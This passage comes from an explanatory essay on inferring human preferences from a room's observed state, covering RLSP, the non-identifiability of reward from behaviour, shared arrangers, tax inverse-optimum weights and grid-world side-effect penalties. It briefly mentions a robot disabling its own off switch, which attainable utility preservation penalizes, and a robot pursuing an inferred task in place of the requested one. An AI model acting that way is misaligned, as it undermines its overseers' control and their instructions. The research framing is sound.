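If she does not: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.52

The posterior probability that she cares is 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.52), or 0.63. Seeing the vase intact also lowers the probability that anyone used the room from 0.50 to 0.29.

Assuming a longer history makes the inference worse. In this version of the example, where Alice treats each trip as a separate choice, the posterior peaks at 0.63 and falls back to 0.52 when the observer assumes fifty trips. Even a careful Alice would have only a 9% chance of passing the vase fifty times without an accident, so the observer becomes about 96% sure that nobody was there.

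To learn about her preferences, the observer needs other evidence that she was in the room, such as a worn path in the carpet or a cup of tea that is still warm. If that evidence raises the probability that someone used the room to 0.9 before the observer considers the vase, five intact trips give a posterior of 0.86. At 0.99, they give 0.95. People seem to make this kind of judgment easily, and psychologists have studied how in experiments, but RLSP assumes with probability 1 that someone used the room.

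### Wanted by everyone, arranged by nobody

An observer could get all of this right and still miss things that people want very much. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need oxygen because their ancestors evolved in air that contained it, and they would object strongly if a machine removed it. But human choices do not explain why the oxygen is there, so RLSP does not infer from its presence that anyone wants it.

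The algorithm would also return a weight of zero for something people do not care about, and a robot that interpreted the result as indifference would have no reason to avoid using up the oxygen. With carbon dioxide, the algorithm might infer a false preference. People have raised its concentration in the air by burning fuel for heat and transport. If the algorithm correctly attributed the increase to human choices but lacked features for heat and transport, it might infer that people prefer having more carbon dioxide in the air.

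Shah and colleagues expect this to matter little for household robots and more for more capable systems, but it can happen in homes too. Alice's bedroom may be quiet because it faces a quiet street, and she may care a great deal about the quiet. If the observer models only what she has done since she moved in, it learns nothing from the silence, and a robot might vacuum at two in the morning. A longer horizon could help here, because she may have chosen the apartment for its quiet street, but it could not help with the oxygen, since no one chose that.

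The cruder rule of changing as little as possible does better in these cases. A robot that avoids altering the air will leave the oxygen alone, even with no information about who put it there or who needs it. The preference-based method has an advantage only where people influenced the outcome, so a designer who relies on it has a reason to keep the robot somewhat cautious about changing anything else.

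### When even the behavior does not reveal the reward

Even if we knew exactly what Alice did, we still couldn't be sure what she wanted, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They imagine an observer that knows the environment perfectly and also knows a person's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behavior and includes her biases and mistakes.

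Any reward fits the observed behavior if the observer is free to choose the planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behavior. Suppose the observer knows that Alice always walks around the vase. She may want the vase whole and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want it broken and reliably choose the worst way to achieve that. She may also want nothing and walk around it out of habit, or enjoy each step of the detour for its own sake and never think further ahead. All four explanations fit her past walks and predict the same future ones.

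If people acted optimally, an observer could narrow down their rewards by watching them in enough different environments. More observation cannot resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the observer in their setting already knows everything the person would do. They compare this ambiguity to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

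The usual solution to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that preferring simplicity does not help. The program for an Alice who wants the opposite and always acts against her own wants needs only a few extra instructions to reverse the signs, so it is about as short as the program for the sensible explanation. The program for an Alice who acts from habit can be even shorter, because it need contain little more than her behavior.

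These results depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation can be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that an accurate account of human planning is more complex than the trivial ones. It would have to state how strong each bias is, for example how far an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay, and why that effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is less certain, but the reversal of signs does not depend on it, and the sign matters most when a robot is deciding whether to protect a vase or smash it.

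The mistake could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy a robot follows, there is some reward under which its shortfall from the best possible total is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward. A robot that has not ruled out any rewards therefore has no safe course of action, even a cautious one.

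They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share some assumptions of this kind.

RLSP's model of Alice is one such assumption. Only the product of β and the weights affects her behavior, so reversing the signs of both would leave every probability unchanged but describe an Alice who usually does what she likes least. RLSP excludes this possibility by setting β to 1 in advance. That assumption is surely right about most people on most days, but the designer supplies it rather than inferring it from the vase.

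Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong to assume that people make only random mistakes, because real mistakes often follow a pattern and a repeated mistake biases the inferred preferences. If Alice forgets to close the garden gate every evening, someone using a Boltzmann model will infer that she likes it open.

An observer in Alice's house has a harder problem than the one they describe. It does not know her policy and may not know how the house works. From one state, it must guess how likely various changes were, decide which were due to Alice and which to the environment, and then separate what she wants from how she plans. Even if it accounted for the dust exactly, it could still infer the opposite of her preferences.

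Experiments can resolve some of these ambiguities but not others. Leaving a clean vase in a locked room for a month would show whether dust settles by itself. If Alice moves out, the vases in her old house will keep getting dusty under one explanation and stay clean under the other. But no test of her behavior can show whether she is a sensible person who loves vases or a perverse one who hates them, because she would act the same way in either case.

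### Can the observer learn the dynamics elsewhere?

Defenders of the method therefore have a good reply to the argument about dust. Dynamics do not depend on anyone's values. A capable AI system will need to know how dust, glass and carpets behave for many other reasons, and it can learn this long before it enters Alice's house. Once it knows that untouched vases gather dust, it will not take the dust as a sign that Alice likes dusty vases.

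The reply works for much of physics. A robot can learn what happens to vases when no one is around by observing them in buildings it knows are empty. It can also run its own experiments. Because it always knows which actions it took, it can separate their effects from everything else. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn the dynamics while it acts and update its estimate of people's preferences as its model improves.

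A system that learns mostly by watching will rely on recordings of other people, which are harder to learn from. The system is learning the dynamics to find out which changes people caused, but to estimate the dynamics, it already needs to know which action someone took, or at least which changes came from an action.

Research on learning from video has run into this circle. When nobody has labeled a video, a system can guess what someone did between one frame and the next. These guesses are called *latent actions*. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) describes how changes unrelated to the person interfere with them. It cites earlier work showing that a model may capture these changes instead of the person's actions when the changes vary more. In a video of Alice's living room, the guesses could reflect moving sunlight and a flapping curtain more than her hand putting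 down a cup.

A little outside information can break this circularity. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* reports promising results from one method that adds a small number of labeled actions and another that adds measurements of how things move across the image. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) describes VPT, a system that used a small amount of labeled gameplay to learn to label a vast number of internet videos. The paper also notes that another method, LAPO, often recovers meaningful actions with no labels at all, so the theoretical ambiguity does not always cause trouble in practice.

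*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* examines when the answer is unique in principle. It relies on comparing people. The data show who was acting in each recording, but not what they did. The method assumes that a person's identity affects what happens next only through the action they choose, so if two people get different results in the same situation, the difference must come from their actions.

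In the dusty vases example, an observer who saw only Alice's house could not tell whether she liked dust or strongly disliked it. Now suppose Bob lives alone in a similar house, where only 20% of the vases are dusty. If people can add dust but not remove it, then at most 20% of untouched vases get dusty by themselves, so Alice must have caused most of the dust in her house. In the earlier table, that puts d between 0 and 0.20 and her liking for dust between 3.0 and 3.5 units.

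That answer assumes the two houses would be equally dusty if nobody lived in them. If Alice lives beside a quarry, the comparison wrongly attributes the quarry's dust to her. The answer also depends on whether Bob can remove dust. If he owns a cloth, dust may settle on every vase in both houses, and the houses may differ only because he wipes his vases and she doesn't wipe hers. To rule this out, the observer needs to know about the people as well as the dust, including whether they own cloths and how they clean.

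So an observer can learn the dynamics without already knowing what Alice did, provided it has some labeled actions, even if only its own. But this general knowledge isn't enough to establish the facts about one house and its history. The observer may know exactly how dust settles and still not know whether a cleaner came on Tuesdays, whether the gate was locked last month, or whether Alice could reach the top shelf. An error about any of these can change what it concludes about Alice.

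A very capable system could fill many of these gaps with good guesses. It would know that most people can reach a table and that few people dirty vases on purpose. But the second fact is already about what people want. A system that uses it to interpret the dust has learned about human preferences from some other source, and the vases in the house add little to what it knows about them.

### Formal tests for an agent

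Another approach is to ask what makes something an agent. If there were a reliable test for this, an observer could use it to tell whether the room had been shaped by a person with goals or by a process like settling dust.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but its size would be the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A company that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would choose other prices if its customers were different.

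They turn this into a procedure and illustrate it with a mouse that stands on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the change. If the mouse starts to choose left, its choice responds to where the cheese is. The next step is to test what the mouse wants. When its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

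The same test would work on Alice if she were there. Someone could replace the vase with a steel one that looks identical, tell her, and watch whether she still walks around it. If she starts taking the short way, she was avoiding the vase because it could break.

Nobody can run this test on a person who has left. The test needs data from interventions that the agent knows about and can respond to, and an observer in an empty room has only s_0. The observer can reason that Alice would have adapted, since people generally do, but that only confirms that she is an agent and doesn't show whether she ever went near the vase.

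Even where experiments are possible, the test depends on assuming some of what an observer would like to find out. To prove that the procedure gives fully correct answers, Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent responds optimally to every intervention, which excludes the mistakes and biases that Armstrong and Mindermann worry about. The online summary of the work, also called *Discovering Agents*, adds that whether something counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeler chooses.

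"Discovering Agents" counts a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the house, but the finished thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater that way. Similarly, if a thermostat always keeps a living room at 20 degrees, an observer who wants to learn what people preferred has to consider the engineer who designed it and whoever last turned the dial.

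*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the test can give different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on how someone draws it. Instead of a yes-or-no answer, it proposes a graded measure based on how well a goal predicts what a system does. A graded measure suits thermostats and cats better, but an observer still needs to know what the system did to check the prediction, and an observer in an empty room doesn't have that information.

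The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a method that does not need experiments, called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). The AI starts from a complete hypothesis about the universe and works out which programs are running in it. A human mind can count as one of these programs. An agent is a *precursor* of the AI if it could have prevented the AI from existing. The AI then works out which of its precursors are human and pursues some combination of what they want. These people do not have to be present, because the AI reasons about what they could have done within the hypothesis.

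But the hypothesis would have to contain Alice's mind and her whole history, and an observer with that much information would hardly need to look at her vase. Kosoy also had no concrete plan for separating humans from other agents when she described the idea. And the definition picks out people who could have stopped the AI from existing, such as its engineers, who may never have been to Alice's house. It would also be hard to adapt to the vase. If an arranger is anyone who could have left the vase in a different state, then every visitor who walked past and could have moved it would count, including those who never noticed it.

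## Theory: wishes that an arrangement hides, and arrangements made by many

Even if the observer knows that Alice arranged the room and which changes she made, it can misread her preferences, because people often live with rooms they do not want or no longer want.

### Plans still under way

RLSP ignores everything after s_0, so it wrongly infers that Alice likes having packed moving boxes around. A robot that acted on this inference might carry them back in from the van.

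Suppose packing takes Alice 1 unit of effort, and the observer thinks she is equally likely to like having boxes around by 3 units or dislike it by 1. If nothing after tonight matters to her, she packs with probability 0.88 if she likes boxes and 0.12 if she doesn't. Finding the room packed therefore raises the probability that she likes boxes to 0.88. Now suppose the observer knows that she is moving tomorrow, and that having everything packed by then is worth 6 units to her. She would pack with a probability of at least 0.98 either way, so finding the room packed leaves the probability that she likes boxes at 0.50.

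The formulas can be fixed by replacing the zero that RLSP assigns to everything after s_0 with the reward Alice can still expect from that point on. The basic idea doesn't require the zero, which RLSP inherited from maximum causal entropy IRL. It does less harm there because a recorded demonstration usually ends when the task does.

The observer's model has to include what Alice plans to do in the future, as well as the fact that she has one. If it has no feature for belongings in the new house, a longer future will not explain the boxes. Knowing that her lease ends this month would help, as would seeing the room again next week. Shah and colleagues raise a related worry that an observer that assumes too short a horizon sees only part of a plan with many stages. It may then infer a bad reward, especially if it knows little about how the room started. They did not know how serious this problem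 would be in realistic settings.

### Too busy to tidy

Lindner and Shah give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. We can't infer from the mess how clean he would ideally like the room to be.

If a tidy room is worth v to Bob and an evening spent tidying costs him c, he tidies on a given evening with probability

P(tidies) = 1/(1 + e^−(v − c))

Suppose v is 4 and Bob has a deadline, so an evening is worth 6 to him. He tidies 12% of the time. If he did not care about tidiness and his evenings were worth 2, he would also tidy 12% of the time. His behavior depends only on v − c, so the observer could watch the room for a year without learning which description is right.

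The difference matters a great deal for a robot, because Bob gives up almost nothing when it spends time cleaning. The robot should decide by v alone and clean the room if v is 4. If it instead acts on the preference of −2 that Bob's behavior seems to reveal, it will leave the mess. The inference therefore fails on the jobs where a household robot could be most useful, those that people want done but never get around to. RLSP would make this error with Bob's mess, as it does with the dust that Alice leaves on her vases, unless some feature records that he is working at his desk.

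Anything that reveals c would help. During a vacation, when c is perhaps 1, Bob would tidy 95% of the time if v is 4 and 27% if v is 0. The observer can also compare two parts of the same room. If the desk and the floor take equally long to clear, c is the same for both and cancels out. Suppose Bob clears the desk on half of his evenings and the floor on 12%. The log odds are 0 and −2, so a clear desk is worth 2 units more to him than a clear floor, however busy he is. The robot can therefore clean the desk first, but it still cannot tell whether Bob wants the floor cleaned at all.

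A shortage of money has the same effect. Bob may have lived with a cracked window for a year because he could not afford a new one. To interpret the crack, the observer would need to know what a window costs and what Bob earns.

### Arrangers who are still learning

A person may also arrange a room badly because she has not yet found out what suits her. Suppose Alice has just moved in and is trying out places for her mug. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching such a learner. At each step the learner chooses an action and receives a reward. The observer sees the action but not the reward, and has to estimate the reward function as it goes along.

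How well it can do this depends on how she learns. A *no-regret* learner may make any mistakes at first, as long as the average reward she loses per step, compared with the best choice, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then find the best option by assuming that her last choice was best. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and she loses at most f(T) in total over T steps, an observer that follows this rule loses at most 1 + f(T). When the best choice depends on the state, the bound is the number of states plus f(T).

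The rest of her preferences can stay hidden forever. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of prediction, there is some no-regret learner for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to T, so the average error never disappears. Their proof uses a learner who always does the same thing. Alice may put her mug by the kettle every day because she much prefers it there, or because every place is equally good and she has no reason to try another. Her behavior is identical in both cases, and she makes no mistakes in either. A robot that found the shelf by the kettle full could not infer whether Alice would care where it put the mug instead.

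A Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more, because she sometimes picks worse options and picks the worst ones least often. In this model she chooses according to her current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate approaches the truth over time. The observer counts her choices and works backward:

estimated reward of A − estimated reward of B = (1/β) × ln(times she chose A / times she chose B)

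If the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than the square root of T, the observer's total error grows at that rate too, apart from a logarithmic factor. The observer's average error therefore shrinks toward zero.

The error can shrink slowly. Suppose Alice prefers the shelf by the kettle to the one above the sink by 3 units, and β is 1, but for her first 20 days she doesn't know this and picks at random. The preference inferred from her average counts is only 1.8 after 100 days and 2.8 after 1,000. The guarantee also applies only after she has tried every option, and it is weak for options she rarely picks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture similar bounds on how well the observer can predict her choice probabilities, but have not proved them.

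All of these results assume a record of Alice's actions. An observer that has only s_0 can learn only from actions that leave lasting marks. The mug's position shows only her latest choice, which is all that the rule for no-regret learners uses, although that choice may be an experiment. Screw holes, however, accumulate, so a wall with six holes from badly placed shelves preserves all her beginner's mistakes, and an observer that weights every hole equally will give those mistakes too much influence. It would do better if it knew when she moved in and which holes are old. But even a complete history would not let the observer correct for a mistake that she never notices, such as forgetting to close the garden gate every evening.

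### Wishes that have changed

RLSP assumes that Alice had the same reward function for all T time steps and still has it now. This assumption can fail because people often leave their furniture in place after their preferences change.

Suppose Alice bolted a rowing machine to the floor ten years ago, and the observer is 95% sure that she wanted to row at the time. Suppose also that in any year there is a 5% chance that she switches, from wanting to row to not wanting to or the other way around. The probability that she wants to row today is then

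0.5 + 0.45 × 0.9^10 = 0.66

The evidence about her wishes ten years ago is as good as ever, but it is much less informative about her wishes now. A longer horizon therefore gives the observer more evidence, but the extra evidence is older, a drawback that the vase example does not show.

The calculation is too pessimistic if Alice could easily have removed the machine, because each year that she left it in place was another choice. Likewise, a vase that she walks past every day provides continuing evidence of care, but a concrete patio is hard to remove, so it mostly shows what somebody wanted in the year they poured it.

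To correct the inference, the observer needs to know when things happened. A thick layer of dust on the seat, for example, means that nobody has rowed for months. The robot could also ask. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot might tell Alice when the reward it has inferred conflicts with her instructions, and ask her for more information. If she tells it to sell the rowing machine, the conflict is a fairly good sign that the old evidence no longer reflects what she wants.

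### Two people, one room

So far each room has had a single arranger. Now suppose Alice and Bob share an apartment with one large table. Alice wants it clear, by 3 units. Bob is building a model ship and wants to leave it out, also by 3 units. Every evening, one of them is the last to deal with the table and decides how it looks overnight. Alice tidies more often, so she has the last word on 80% of evenings. The probability of finding the table clear is

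0.8 × 0.953 + 0.2 × 0.047 = 0.77

An observer that assumes a single arranger will model the arranger as one Boltzmann-rational person who leaves the table clear 77% of the time, and will infer that this person prefers a clear table by 1.2 units. Neither person in the apartment has this preference. It also differs from the plain average of their preferences, which is 0, and from the average weighted by how often each of them decides, which is 1.8.

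| Evenings on which Alice has the last word | Probability that the table is clear | Preference of the imaginary single arranger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 0.77 | Clear by 1.2 |
| 95% | 0.91 | Clear by 2.3 |
| 100% | 0.95 | Clear by 3.0 |

The top row is perhaps the most misleading. Two people who both care strongly about the table look like one person who does not care at all, so a robot would act as if the state of the table didn't matter. Further down, the inferred preference gets stronger only because Alice is around more, even though both flatmates' wishes stay the same. If Bob works nights, the observer will treat his absences as evidence of a preference for a clear table.

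Looking at the table for longer will not fix this, because a single arranger who mildly prefers a clear table explains the 77% just as well as two flatmates who disagree. Knowing that there are two people is not enough either. Suppose the observer sees the table while Bob is away for a month, finds it clear 95% of the time, and correctly infers that Alice wants it clear by 3. If it also knows that she decides how the table is left on 80% of evenings, it can work out that Bob wants his ship left out by 3. If it thinks she decides on 60% of evenings, it will conclude that Bob is indifferent. To recover what each person wants, the observer has to know how often each of them decided, or find places that only one of them arranges, such as their bedrooms.

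Shah and colleagues suggest looking for what a room's users have in common, since they may have different tasks but share background conditions, such as not breaking vases. An observer could fit one reward for the shared conditions and a separate one for each person's task. The robot would then follow the shared reward together with its own instructions, and ignore Alice's and Bob's tasks. This is a sensible way to protect the vase, because both of them walk around it, but it doesn't help with the table, where their wishes conflict.

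### What a tax schedule implies about rich and poor

Economists have studied a much larger joint arrangement, the tax system, in a similar way. Normally they choose a rule for weighing the interests of rich and poor and calculate the best income tax under that rule. With the *inverse-optimum* method, they start from the taxes a country actually has and calculate the weights that would make those taxes the best ones. A weight of 0.5 on a group means that giving its members one more dollar is worth as much as 50 cents spread evenly over the whole population. Isaak and Jessen (2023) write in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights* that if the tax system is optimal, the cost of giving a group one euro must equal the weighted benefit.

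Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, explain the calculation with a thought experiment. A government raises taxes by a small amount for everyone above a certain income. Some people near that income work less because extra work now pays less, which reduces the revenue. The government divides the extra revenue that remains equally among everyone. If the existing schedule is already the best by the government's own standards, the gain from these payments must equal the loss to the people taxed more, or the government would already have made the change. Likewise, Alice would have broken the vase long ago if she had wanted it broken.

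Solving for the average weight S on people above the line gives

S = 1 − [t/(1 − t)] × [ε/(1 + ε)] × a

In this formula, t is the marginal tax rate at the line, the share of an extra euro of earnings that goes in tax. The elasticity, ε, measures how strongly people adjust their work to their take-home pay, and a describes how quickly the number of people falls as earning power rises. If t is 50% and a is 3, S is 0.73 when ε is 0.1 and zero when ε is 0.5. An S of zero would mean that the government places no value on the money of people above the line.

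The French data produce a wider gap. For single people in 1995, with health insurance contributions counted as a tax, Bourguignon and Spadaro estimate a weight of 0.42 on the top tenth if ε is 0.1, and −1.84 if ε is 0.5. A negative weight means the government would count it as a gain if these people lost money, even if nobody else received any. Both values of ε are within the range other economists have estimated. As with the dust on Alice's vases, a disagreement about how the world responds to people's choices can reverse the sign of the inferred preference.

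*Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) emphasizes that the elasticity that matters is the one the people setting the taxes believed in. The same point applies to rooms. Alice must have known that the vase would otherwise break for her detour to show that she cares about it.

With a conventional elasticity of 0.3, they find that U.S. federal taxes in 1990, 2000 and 2010 imply a weight above 0.6 on the top 1% of earners. Economists usually assume that this weight is close to zero. The implied weight was much lower in 1980, before the tax reform of 1986 helped bring the top rate on earnings down from 50% to 28%. Americans may have come to value the income of the rich more highly, or their values may have stayed the same and the old tax code reflected them poorly. An observer who finds that Alice has moved all her furniture must likewise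 decide whether she changed her mind or corrected a mistake.

### Power or shared values

A tax schedule may reflect who had the power to set it more than what a society believes about rich and poor. Bourguignon and Spadaro largely accept this objection. They conclude that the French authorities either believed that taxes have little effect on work, placed a negative value on the income of the rich, or were not maximizing anything. They think the last two explanations are more likely, and add that political forces may shape real tax schedules more than a well-defined social goal does.

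Evidence from the Netherlands supports the objection. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, applied the method to the parties' detailed election proposals. Every party gave more weight to middle incomes than to the poor, which is hard to derive from any common principle of fairness. In an earlier version, Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016) attributed the pattern to politics, which lets middle-income groups lower their own taxes at the expense of those below and above them. Jacobs and colleagues also found that all the parties' weights hardly differed from those implied by the existing tax system. The parties may all have agreed with that system, or they may have started from it and changed little.

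The shared table shows that a weight can come from something other than a judgment about fairness. Suppose an economist knows that Alice prefers a clear table with strength 3 and Bob prefers a covered one with strength 3, and treats the apartment as a small government with a single set of values. The weights that produce a preference of 1.2 for a clear table are 0.70 for Alice and 0.30 for Bob. Alice gets the larger weight because she more often decides how the table is left, and Bob never agreed to that. The economist also has an easier task than an observer in a shared room, because the inverse-optimum method takes each person's preferences as given and solves only for the weights, while the observer has to infer both.

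Lockwood and Weinzierl doubt that the broad shape of the US income tax could serve narrow interests for long, because it is one of the country's most visible and most debated policies. If it does serve them, they argue, the weights still describe whoever made the decision, perhaps a pivotal voter or a committee in Congress, and show how far that person or group moved policy away from what the public wanted. They add that strange-looking weights measure how much the standard theory leaves out.

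The second reply is the strongest, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the weights are the public's. Lockwood and Weinzierl's evidence on that claim is mixed. In opinion surveys, only a minority of Americans think that ordinary citizens' concerns influence policy, and a large majority want high earners to pay more. But in a new survey, they found that people's answers may depend on what information they receive first. They conclude that existing data are not enough to tell whether the schedule fails to reflect the public's views, the public holds unconventional values, or people believe that taxes discourage work more than economists think.

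Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, finds a use for the weights without settling this. Using all U.S. income tax returns from 2012, Hendren estimates a weight of about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution and 0.65 at the top, and interprets them as costs to the government. A one-dollar tax cut for high earners costs about 65 cents, because they respond by earning more and paying tax on it. An extra dollar for low earners costs about $1.15, because some of them adjust their earnings to receive a larger tax credit. By changing the tax schedule, the government could therefore take one dollar from low earners and give about $1.77 to high earners. This exchange rate doesn't depend on who designed the schedule or why, but it also doesn't show whether anyone wants to make the trade.

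## Simulation: small grid worlds

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in simulated rooms. Each room is a *grid world*, a floor divided into squares on which Alice and the robot move one square at a time. The researchers gave the algorithm nearly all the knowledge an observer needs to infer anything from a room's condition, including the features, Alice's possible actions and the exact dynamics. They also kept the rooms small enough for the algorithm to go through every state.

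The researchers designed each room to bring out some property of the method, and they chose both where Alice began and what the robot found. The results therefore show how RLSP behaves when most of its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in a real house or whether a real person would leave the same traces as a Boltzmann-rational Alice.

### A request with something missing

Each test has a *true reward*, which covers everything Alice wants, and a *specified reward*, which is what she tells the robot. In most of the tests the specified reward omits something. Alice wants the robot at the purple door and the vase whole, for example, but she mentions only the door. RLSP infers a third reward from s_0, and the robot acts on a weighted sum:

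final reward = inferred reward + λ × specified reward

The number λ sets how much the request counts. The robot's score is its expected true reward as a fraction of what the best policy would earn.

Adding the two rewards is awkward because they usually conflict. The inferred reward favors the room as it is, while Alice makes a request because she wants something to change. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a messy room, where Alice might ask for cleaning but the inferred reward would not favor it.

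Suppose Bob's habits suggest that he prefers his mess by 2 units, and the observer has inferred a penalty of 1.18 for breaking a vase from seeing it intact in the same room. Bob asks the robot to clean, and the specified reward for a clean room is 1. The robot will clean only if λ is above 2. If walking around the vase reduces the specified reward by 0.2, the robot will spare the vase only if λ is below 5.9, so any value between 2 and 5.9 works. But if the detour reduces the reward by 0.8, λ has to be below 1.5 to save the vase, so no value of λ makes the robot both clean the room and spare the vase.

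Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they compared. Researchers who wrote the true reward themselves can check each value of λ against it, but the owner of a household robot cannot.

Shah and colleagues also tried using the request as a prior. In this version, RLSP starts from a bell curve centered on the specified weights and updates it on the observed state. This looks more principled because it combines the two by Bayes's rule, but the prior assumes that Alice's own reward probably resembles her request. They point out that this is predictably false, since she has been arranging the room to suit herself and is now asking for something different. In the vase, train and battery rooms, the two methods scored about the same, though there was some sign that addition was less sensitive to the choice of trade-off. Addition also works when the two rewards use different features.

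Another option is to rank the two goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Sandhya Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the robot puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects as far as it can within an allowed loss of task performance, which someone still has to set. Bob's robot would then clean the room no matter how much he seemed to like the mess, and it would go around the vase if the detour fell within the allowance.

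### Rivals that protect the present state

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two methods that protect the room without estimating why it is the way it is. The simpler one penalizes any deviation from the observed state:

final reward = specified reward − λ × distance between f(s) and f(s_0)

If the features include both broken vases and dust, this robot protects the dust as well.

The other rival is relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed at the AI company DeepMind. It penalizes a robot for losing access to states that it could still have reached if it had done nothing:

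penalty = average over all states s of max(reachability of s after doing nothing − reachability of s now, 0)

In the version that Shah and colleagues used, the reachability of a state in a room without chance events is 1 if the robot can get there in any number of steps and 0 if it cannot. Moving a chair brings no penalty, because the robot can move it back. The robot is penalized for breaking a vase, because it can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole.

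Krakovna and colleagues wanted the penalty to grow with the damage. A simpler penalty, which depends only on whether the robot can still return to the comparison state, is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so after the first accident the robot has no reason to avoid breaking the rest. Their relative reachability penalty only partly solves this problem. In a room with ten vases where nothing else can break, smashing one vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.50. Smashing a second brings the total to 0.75, but the tenth adds only 0.001.

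The comparison with doing nothing matters in places that change by themselves. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. A robot that uses relative reachability but compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt, because the sushi can't be recovered once the customer has eaten it. A robot that compares the world with what would have happened without it leaves the dish alone. Shah and colleagues used this second comparison, and their version of relative reachability was among the best performers in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, so RLSP was tested against a strong method.

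They did not test a close relative, attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced. It measures how an action changes the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

Here Q_i is the most reward the robot could expect under the i-th goal. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, since a robot that disables its own off switch can expect more reward under nearly every goal. The goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behavior. With a perfect model of its surroundings, their robot avoided the side effect in all five of their grid worlds, while a robot using relative reachability did so in three.

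These penalties also depend on an assumption about who or what arranged the world. Turner and colleagues explain that protecting the starting state relies on that state having been set up well. Comparing the world with how it would be if the robot had never acted relies on the processes already under way to keep things good. Their own method makes a new comparison between acting and doing nothing at every step, which allows for people and other processes that respond to what the robot does. None of these versions requires the robot to know who arranged the world or what they wanted.

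### Which methods passed

The table gives the results when RLSP knew exactly where Alice had started.

| Room | Specified reward alone | Penalty on any deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Batteries, easy | Passes | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Passes |
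| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the first room, RLSP infers that Alice dislikes broken vases, and the robot walks around the vase. RLSP also infers that she slightly likes carpets, because most routes to the door where she ended up cross one. This second preference is spurious but harmless here.

The toy train environment most directly tests whether a method can distinguish Alice's effects from the environment's. The train runs along a fixed track and breaks if anyone steps on it. Each possible position of the train has its own feature, and the train is in one of these positions when the robot first observes it. The robot that penalizes all deviation immediately breaks the train to keep it there. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, because the train would be there whatever Alice wanted, but it does infer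 that she wants the train unbroken. It can separate Alice's effects from the train's own motion only because the researchers told it how the train moves.

In the apple room, Alice makes no request, so the specified reward is zero. The room has three trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP infers that she likes apples in the basket and dislikes them on the trees, so the robot keeps picking. Both rival methods were bound to fail, because a penalty can only give a robot reasons not to act. Attainable utility preservation would have failed for the same reason. The result shows that RLSP can infer a task and carry it out, which the penalties were never meant to do. Shah and colleagues were not sure that RLSP should do this, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gives it.

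The battery room is a fairer test. The train no longer breaks, but it stops after ten time steps unless someone puts in a new battery. There were two batteries when Alice started, and one is left when the robot arrives, with the train still running. She wants the robot to go to the purple door and the train to keep running. In the easy version she mentions both goals, and in the hard version she mentions only the door.

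Both of the other methods penalize using up the last battery as damage. They pass the easy version if λ makes the penalty small enough for the request to outweigh it, but they fail the hard version by letting the train stop. RLSP passes both versions, because the missing battery and the running train suggest that Alice has been using batteries to keep the train going.

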